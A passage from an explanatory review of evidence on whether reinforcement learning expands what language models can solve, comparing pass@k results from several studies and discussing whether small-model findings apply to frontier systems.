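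The study also fine-tuned the same base model on expert searches for the same 200 training questions. The fine-tuned model solved 3 bridge questions that the base model could not, but failed 7 that the base model could solve, so training on good examples doesn't always extend what a model can solve. The GRPO model solved 9 bridge questions that the fine-tuned model did not, while the fine-tuned model solved 1 that the GRPO model did not (p = 0.02). The fine-tuned model's searches were also much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, it used about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the GRPO model.

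The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning shifting probability towards search strategies that the base model already used. On the five bridge questions that only the trained model solved, the base model found the right first paragraph but failed to use it properly in the next step. Whether this counts as a new ability again depends on how many attempts the base model gets.

### Larger models and frontier systems

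Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion. The 14B models in *The Invisible Leash* gained and lost fewer queries than the 1.5B ones, but they had different base models and training, so this doesn't show an effect of size. Sun and colleagues saw the same sudden improvement on HAS when they trained a 14B Nemotron model. Its success rate on the training queries rose, but they didn't count how many queries it could solve beforehand.

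None of these studies compares a frontier model with its own checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. Outsiders rarely have access to that checkpoint, which they need to count newly solved queries. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5 on their tasks, but only in its released form. When a new frontier model solves a problem that its predecessor couldn't, the improvement may come from pretraining, size, data or tools as well as from reinforcement learning.

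The small-model results may not carry over to frontier training in either direction. A developer with more compute can train for longer, on more varied tasks, and with more samples per query, so the model is more likely to find a rare correct answer to learn from. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of samples per training query from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly at large k, though the base model still overtook the trained one. A stronger base model also sometimes answers harder queries correctly, so reinforcement learning can start from harder queries.

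### Which premise each result attacks

The table compares the results with the sceptical argument. A resampling control matters most for claims about gains on scattered queries, but a large net loss can be convincing without one.

| Result | Bearing on the argument | Second batch from the base model? |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Supports the premise that base models catch up at large k | No |
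| Qin and colleagues | Found no significant rise in pass@64 on MATH-500 and no newly solved test queries, though two training queries became solvable | Yes, five batches before and five after training |
| Wu and colleagues | Support the premise for totals, but found three puzzle tasks where the base model didn't catch up | No |
| Chen and colleagues, standard training | Attack the assumption that a falling total rules out gains | No |
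| Chen and colleagues, training only on failed queries | Attack the assumption that standard runs are representative | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Attack the same assumption, and contradict the conclusion for one family of tasks | No, but 12,800 failures make one almost unnecessary |
| Zhai and colleagues | Attack the premise that base models catch up, for questions that need several searches | No, only the maths queries as a partial substitute |

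A different objection is that pass@k at large k can overstate what a base model can solve, because some correct answers may come from faulty reasoning or lucky guesses. A resampling control would not remove either.
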